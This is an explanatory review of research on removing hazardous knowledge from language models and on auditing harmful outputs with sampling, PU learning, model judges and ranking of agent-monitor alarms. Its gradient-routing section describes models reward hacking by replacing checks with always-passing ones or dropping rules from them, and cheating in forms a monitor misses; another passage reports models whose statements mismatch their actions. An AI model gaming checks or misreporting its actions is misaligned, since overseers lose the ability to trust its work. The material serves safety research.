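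This supports the earlier finding on more realistic subjects, although 60% is still far from zero. Some of what remains is general skill with language, which helps a model predict text on any subject. Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that removal improved with size, but their training data was fully labeled, so it is still unknown whether absorption works as well at that scale. They also acknowledge that they haven't confirmed that absorption explains their result.

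Filtering has improved too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical knowledge by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models grew. They found that even a poor classifier can work well if the developer lowers its threshold and accepts losing more harmless text.

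Shilov and colleagues are more pessimistic about filtering at scale, because larger models may learn dangerous skills from a handful of missed documents. The disagreement partly depends on which documents the classifier misses. Lowering the threshold catches harmful documents that score just below it, but not ones the classifier rates as clearly safe. Routing could help with the latter if the network being trained detects their similarity to labeled harmful documents when the classifier doesn't.

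All of these pretraining methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted masking to finished models made up of many "experts", only a few of which process each token. They add new experts, train them on hazardous text while general text trains the old ones, and then delete the new experts. Some hazardous knowledge stays in the old experts, so they then apply RMU lightly. For one such model, Qwen3.5, the treatment reduced the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%. After further training on 250 million tokens, the score rose to 42.8%. With the best alternative method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

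### Harm of a kind nobody labeled

Reweighting flags can't help with harm that is never flagged. Routing might help if the unflagged harm relies on the same neurons as the flagged harm. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues tested this on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by cheating. They added two small sets of neurons, one of them removable, to an already trained model. Training on attempts that a monitor flagged changed only the removable set, while training on unflagged attempts changed both. The flags did not affect the reward, so the model earned no extra reward by hiding its cheating from the monitor.

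In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles and returned both its solution and the code that checked it. The monitor detected cheating only when the model replaced the check with one that always passes. When flagged attempts were penalized, the model stopped doing this but removed one of the puzzle's rules from the check in about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model cheated in 1.6% of attempts after the routed part of the model was deleted, down from 4.7% before training.

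However, this result provides little evidence about absorption. The full model kept using the flagged trick during training because it already earned the reward. It never took up the unflagged tricks, so the removable neurons had little to absorb. Six simpler tasks provide better evidence, because in some of them the model used unflagged tricks throughout training. In one task, answers earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor missed "indeed". Penalties taught the model to say "indeed" constantly, while routing largely removed the habit of adding any of these words. But the flagged and unflagged behaviors in this task were very similar, since they differed only in which filler word the model used.

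Even a difference this small could make the method fail. When Ward and colleagues swapped the flagged and unflagged forms in a task with sums and similar filler words, the model still cheated about 60% of the time. Swapping them in two other tasks did little harm, and they attribute this to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the cheating. A developer who knows only the flagged forms can't tell which case applies.

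Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which involved cheating. They labeled a random 20% of the cheating sessions, the same fraction as in the 100,000-output example. The resulting model did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30% of the tasks under the same prompt. Without that instruction, models trained with most of the methods rarely cheated, and the differences between methods were unclear. Each method was trained only once, and because the labels were assigned at random, the experiment does not test what happens when an entire kind of cheating goes unlabeled.

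Absorption may not explain these results. If the removable neurons already make cheating likely, the network has little to learn from an unflagged example of cheating, so the example changes the whole network less. In exploratory tests on the simpler tasks, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation between gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported.

### Knowledge with safe and harmful uses

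Removing knowledge from a model affects everyone who uses it. A poisoner and a nurse need the same facts about drug doses, so a model that has lost those facts can't help either of them. Better labels wouldn't change this. The 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment in the Wikipedia test shows how much related knowledge can be lost along with the target.

Cloud and colleagues nevertheless think routing could have an advantage over filtering. A model might learn enough from general biology texts to design a biological weapon, and a filter could prevent this only by deleting most of those texts. Routing might isolate the narrower skill, so that it could be removed while leaving other biology knowledge in place. This is plausible if the dangerous skill needs computation that ordinary biology doesn't, but none of these experiments measured the ability to design a weapon. Removal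 also doesn't protect against a user who puts the missing information in the prompt.

A developer can avoid some of the loss by keeping two versions of the model. Hospitals could use the complete network, while the public gets the one without the reserved part. In Shilov and colleagues' main setup, even the complete network performed poorly on biology, with a compute penalty of 85% before the deletion. Letting biology text change more of the network reduced the penalty before the deletion to 30%, and the penalty after it was still 88%. Roland and colleagues' separate modules would let a developer grant access to virology but not cybersecurity. The developer would still have to decide who gets which version, and a poisoner with a hospital account would have the same access as a nurse.

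## Human review and random audits

A developer who has trained a filter needs to know how many harmful outputs it catches and how many safe ones it blocks. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) shows how to estimate both without any outputs known to be safe. Let R be the share of held-out flagged outputs that the filter blocks, and B the share of the unlabeled pool that it blocks.

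- Recall, the share of harmful outputs that the filter blocks, is R.
- Precision, the share of blocked outputs that are harmful, is π·R / B.
- The false positive rate, the share of safe outputs that the filter blocks, is (B − π·R) / (1 − π).

All three formulas assume random flagging, and the last two also depend on π. In the 100,000-output example, a filter that blocks only type A has R = 50% and B = 1%, so its precision is 100% if π is 2% but 60% if π is 1.2%.

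When some flags are wrong, estimating recall also requires the share of flags that are correct. If 10% of the flags were randomly chosen safe outputs, this filter would block only 45% of the flagged outputs, and Jain and colleagues' correction would bring the estimate back to the true recall of 50%.

No such formula corrects for biased flagging. If all of type B is harmful, the filter still blocks half of the flagged outputs but only 1,000 of the 6,000 harmful ones, so its true recall is 17%. A filter that blocks types A and B has 100% recall on the flagged outputs even if thousands of type C outputs are harmful.

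### Checking outputs at random

A developer can estimate π without relying on flags by drawing outputs at random from the whole log and having a reliable judge check each one. If the judge finds 20 harmful outputs in 1,000, π is between about 1.2% and 3.1% with 95% confidence. Since π·c is 0.4%, the label frequency c is then between 13% and 33%. A few days of reading can therefore rule out a π of 6%, which the flags alone could not do.

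The harmful outputs in the audit are also a random sample of all harmful outputs, so they give an unbiased but rough estimate of recall. If the filter blocks 10 of the 20, its recall could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The 400 flags would give a much narrower range, 45% to 55%, but that range may be centered on the wrong value. Comparing the two estimates can reveal a large bias in the flags. For example, if all type B outputs were harmful, the audit would find about 60 harmful outputs, and the filter would block only about 10 of them.

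Random checks are much less useful for rare harm. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 type C outputs and find no harm. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of type C is harmful, but that could still be up to about 94 outputs. To lower that limit to 10, they would have to check about 24,000 outputs, a quarter of the type. A random audit would need about 120 million checks to find one incident as rare as the break-ins Anthropic found.

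An audit also misses any harm that its judge fails to recognize. Reviewers who would overlook a hidden backdoor in ordinary use may overlook it in an audit too, though an audit can give them more time and context.

### Checking some types more than others

A stratified audit splits the log into groups, checks a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its size. The table shows one way to divide 1,000 checks among the groups if π is 2%.

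| Type | Checks | Harmful found | Harmful in the log, 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 100 | 960 to 1,000 |
| B | 400 | 80 | 810 to 1,210 |
| C | 500 | 0 | 0 to 690 |

Adding up the limits puts π between roughly 1.8% and 2.9%. The lower limit is much better than the 1.2% from simple random checks. The upper limit barely improves because type C is so large that even a tiny rate of harm there adds hundreds of outputs.

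*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applies Neyman allocation, the classical rule for dividing up checks, to human review of AI outputs. The rule makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, which is √(p(1 − p)) if a share p of the group is harmful. In this example, the standard deviation is zero for types A and C, so the rule would put all 1,000 checks in type B. The standard error of the estimate of π would fall from 0.44 percentage points to 0.06, but only if the developer already knew that type C was safe. If type C contained 500 harmful outputs, the audit would miss all of them.

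A developer has to guess the standard deviations in advance, and a model's scores can be a poor basis for the guess. In one case in the same paper, the group with the highest automatic scores received too few checks, although people labeled only 77% of it positive. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which updates the allocation as labels arrive, recommends a minimum number of checks in every group.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, audits its content this way every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that selects items with a probability proportional to

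(number of views) × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant gives even items with very low risk scores some chance of selection. Each violation then counts in inverse proportion to its selection probability, as in the weighting rule for known propensities. If the risk scores get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. The measured violation rate correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to treat a drop in reports as proof of progress.

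When checked responses carry unequal weights, an estimate can depend heavily on a few of them. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested models that call software tools and used a model judge to sort 16,822 of their responses into four classes. The judge found a mismatch between what the tested model said and what it did in 8.6% of the responses. A person rechecked 83 responses, and reweighting the results gave an estimate of 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. Two responses account for more than half of that estimate. They were among 24 checked from the judge's largest class, simple compliance, which contained about 86% of all responses, so each checked response in that class represented about 600.

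### Estimating failures too rare for an audit

Red teams find rare failures, but an input that triggers a failure doesn't by itself show how often the failure occurs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Several methods from 2026 estimate the rate by generating new outputs from the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing each request only once can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely reply to each. Over 10,000 random replies per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

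To estimate such low rates with fewer replies, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sampled replies from that version, and weighted each harmful reply by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10. A typical harmful reply from the unsafe version has a weight of about 1/1,000. In 500 replies, the developer would see about 50 harmful ones from the unsafe version, compared with probably none from the original. Adding the weights of the harmful replies and dividing by 500 would give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

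The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it produces only one of two kinds of harmful reply, the estimate will usually be too low.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a failure survives safety training.

1. Compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token before and after the safety training.
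2. Reverse that change, and continue past the original model until the failure is common. In one example, the failure was code that leaks a secret through its running time, and 124 of 1,024 outputs from the amplified model had it.
3. Use the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the amount of amplification.
4. Extend that line back to the trained model.

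Measuring the rates in this example directly took a few hundred thousand outputs. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With at most about 1,000 labeled outputs, the method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Accuracy within a factor of three is enough to distinguish one failure in 100,000 from one in 1,000, but not to show that an update halved the failure rate. The method also assumes that the line stays straight over a range in which nobody has observed a failure.

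In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without amplification, and periodically shift effort toward unfinished replies whose internal activations suggest a failure is coming.

These methods estimate how often a model will produce a specified failure in response to given prompts, rather than counting the harmful outputs already in a log. They need access to the model's internals or its full token probabilities. The developer must also be able to recognize the failure, so the methods don't help with harm that nobody has thought of.

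### Letting a model label the whole pool

One objection is that a language model can now label the whole pool, so no output needs to stay unlabeled. Dobi and colleagues report that labeling with a model costs less than a tenth as much as human review and takes about a fifteenth of the time, with decisions of similar quality.

But a model's labels are also flags. If the model recognizes overt harm more reliably than subtle harm, its labels have the same bias as those of human reviewers, even if it checks every output. The model also flags some safe outputs. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones, about half of its flags are false.

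A small audit can correct the total. In prediction-powered inference, the estimate is

(share of the pool the model marks harmful) − (average error in the audit),

where the error is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed harmful output and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model catches 80% of the harm in the example and wrongly marks 1% of the safe outputs. It marks 2,580 outputs, or 2.58%. In 1,000 random checks, reviewers would find about 10 false alarms and 4 misses, an average error of 0.6%. The corrected estimate is 1.98%, close to the true 2%. This works even if the model's errors are systematic, because the audit is random.

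The gain in precision depends on how accurate the model is. The standard error falls from 0.44 percentage points with the audit alone to 0.37 when the model's labels are added, according to the variance formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. A refinement called PPI++ weights the model's labels by how informative they are, about 0.6 here, and reduces the error to 0.32, which is equivalent to nearly doubling the number of random checks. A model that caught 90% of the harm and wrongly marked only 0.1% of safe outputs would reduce the error to 0.17, equivalent to more than 6,000 checks.

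An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the model's error rates directly. If the model catches a share r of the harm and wrongly marks a share w of the safe outputs, then

π = (share marked − w) / (r − w).

Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples this method is less precise than prediction-powered inference with the same audit. The error rates must also come from a representative sample of the pool. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that a model's reliability varies across kinds of output, so a single pair of error rates can mislead.

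Neither correction helps much with harm that the model consistently misclassifies as safe. If the model rates 100 harmful type C outputs as safe, 1,000 random checks will include about one of them on average and may well include none. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than human labels alone when there were very few labels. Rare harm can cause a similar problem in a large audit, because only a few of the checked outputs are harmful.

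Reviewers can reduce their work by concentrating checks where the model is least reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that this saves the most work when the model predicts human ratings well in some groups and badly in others. In the example, reviewers could check mostly type B, along with enough of the outputs that the model rates as safe to find harmful ones it misses.

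### Correcting individual verdicts

Prediction-powered inference corrects the total but doesn't show which labels are wrong. Two papers from June 2026 use PU learning to find the wrong ones. Both study model judges that choose the better of two answers, and neither tests judgments of harm. In these papers, "positive" means the judge's choice agrees with a person's.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) present PUAudit in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. The method starts from a small set of comparisons that people have judged. It represents each comparison by the difference between the two answers' internal representations in another model. It then matches a chosen share m of the unverified comparisons to the verified ones they most resemble, and reverses the judge's choice in those that match poorly. The share m plays the role of π.

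With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, PUAudit raised agreement with people from 78.0% to 80.0%. Mistral-7B, a much weaker judge, gained 8 to 26 percentage points depending on the type of question. But the method depends heavily on m. In one test where the judge alone agreed with people 78.1% of the time, setting m to 0.9 raised agreement to 81.2%, but 0.7 lowered it to 74.9% and 0.5 to 61.8%. The paper says performance is not highly sensitive to moderate changes in m, yet setting m to 0.7, less than 10 points below the true share, lowered agreement by 3.2 points. PUAudit estimates m from held-out human labels, so it needs something like an audit sample before it can begin.

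In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) present a method that selects which comparisons people should check. On coding questions, it raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2% using about 101 human checks. Four standard methods, each using 590 checks, lowered it. In simulations, the method worked about equally well whether the initial checks were chosen at random or based on the features. GPT-5.4 still disagreed with people on about a third of the comparisons, so it can't replace them as a judge.

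### Ranking a monitor's alarms

Reviewers often have more alarms than they can read. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied safety monitors that raise an alarm when an AI agent's actions look dangerous. They tested four combinations of monitor and dataset, with 510 alarms in total. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms in each combination were false, and the monitors' scores hardly separated false alarms from genuine ones.

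They treated this as a PU problem with the classes reversed, so "positive" means safe. The alarms are the unlabeled pool, and the goal is to rank the false ones at the top so that reviewers can clear them first. For each combination, the learner also has 40 known-safe trajectories that the monitor accepted.

This is an extreme case of biased labeling. The labeled set contains only safe trajectories that passed the monitor, so it can never include a false alarm. A learner that simply compares the two sets will relearn the monitor's decisions, including its mistakes. As with harm that is never flagged, reweighting can't fix this. SAR-EM, the method described earlier for feature-dependent flagging, did only slightly better than random order.

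Yan and colleagues tried to bridge the gap in several steps.

1. Train a classifier to tell accepted trajectories from alarms, and shift the representations of the known safe ones toward the boundary between the two groups.
2. Train a model to rank safe trajectories above alarms, with less pressure to push down alarms that might be false.
3. Train three such models, and teach a final one the ordering on which they broadly agree.
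4. Adjust the ranking using similarities among the alarms and between the alarms and the known safe trajectories.

Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. For each false alarm in the ranked list, they calculated the share of alarms up to and including it that were false. AUPRC is roughly the average of those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100, while a random one scores about the percentage of alarms that are false, which averages 49 here. The last two columns show how many false alarms reviewers would find by reading the top 5% or 20% of each list, averaged over three training runs for PULDA and the full method.

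| Ranking | AUPRC | False alarms in top 27 | False alarms in top 104 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random order (expected) | 49 | 13 | 49 |
| Monitor's own score | 53.4 | 12 | 50 |
| SAR-EM | 54.1 | 12 | 52 |
| Model judge | 57.8 | 18 | 50 |
| PULDA, the best earlier PU method | 59.2 | 17 | 53 |
| Full method | 64.4 | 23 | 65 |

Only part of the improvement comes from accounting for the monitor's selection. Steps 1 and 2 raised AUPRC by 1.9 points over a basic PU model, and the later steps added another 4.1. Increasing the number of known safe trajectories per combination from 10 to 80 also raised AUPRC from 59.3 to 66.5. The comparison with a model judge is weak evidence about current models, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

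The ranking is still far from reliable. It placed a randomly chosen false alarm above a randomly chosen genuine one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random order. Of the 104 alarms ranked most likely to be false, 39 were genuine. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, 638 of them false, AUPRC was 28.7, compared with 24.4 for PULDA and about 17 for random order. Only 94 of the roughly 200 alarms in the top 5% of that list were false, so a company that dismissed them all without reading them would have missed more than 100 genuine warnings. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review.

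The ranked list contains only cases that triggered an alarm, however good the ranking becomes. To estimate how much harm the monitor misses, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the sessions it accepted.
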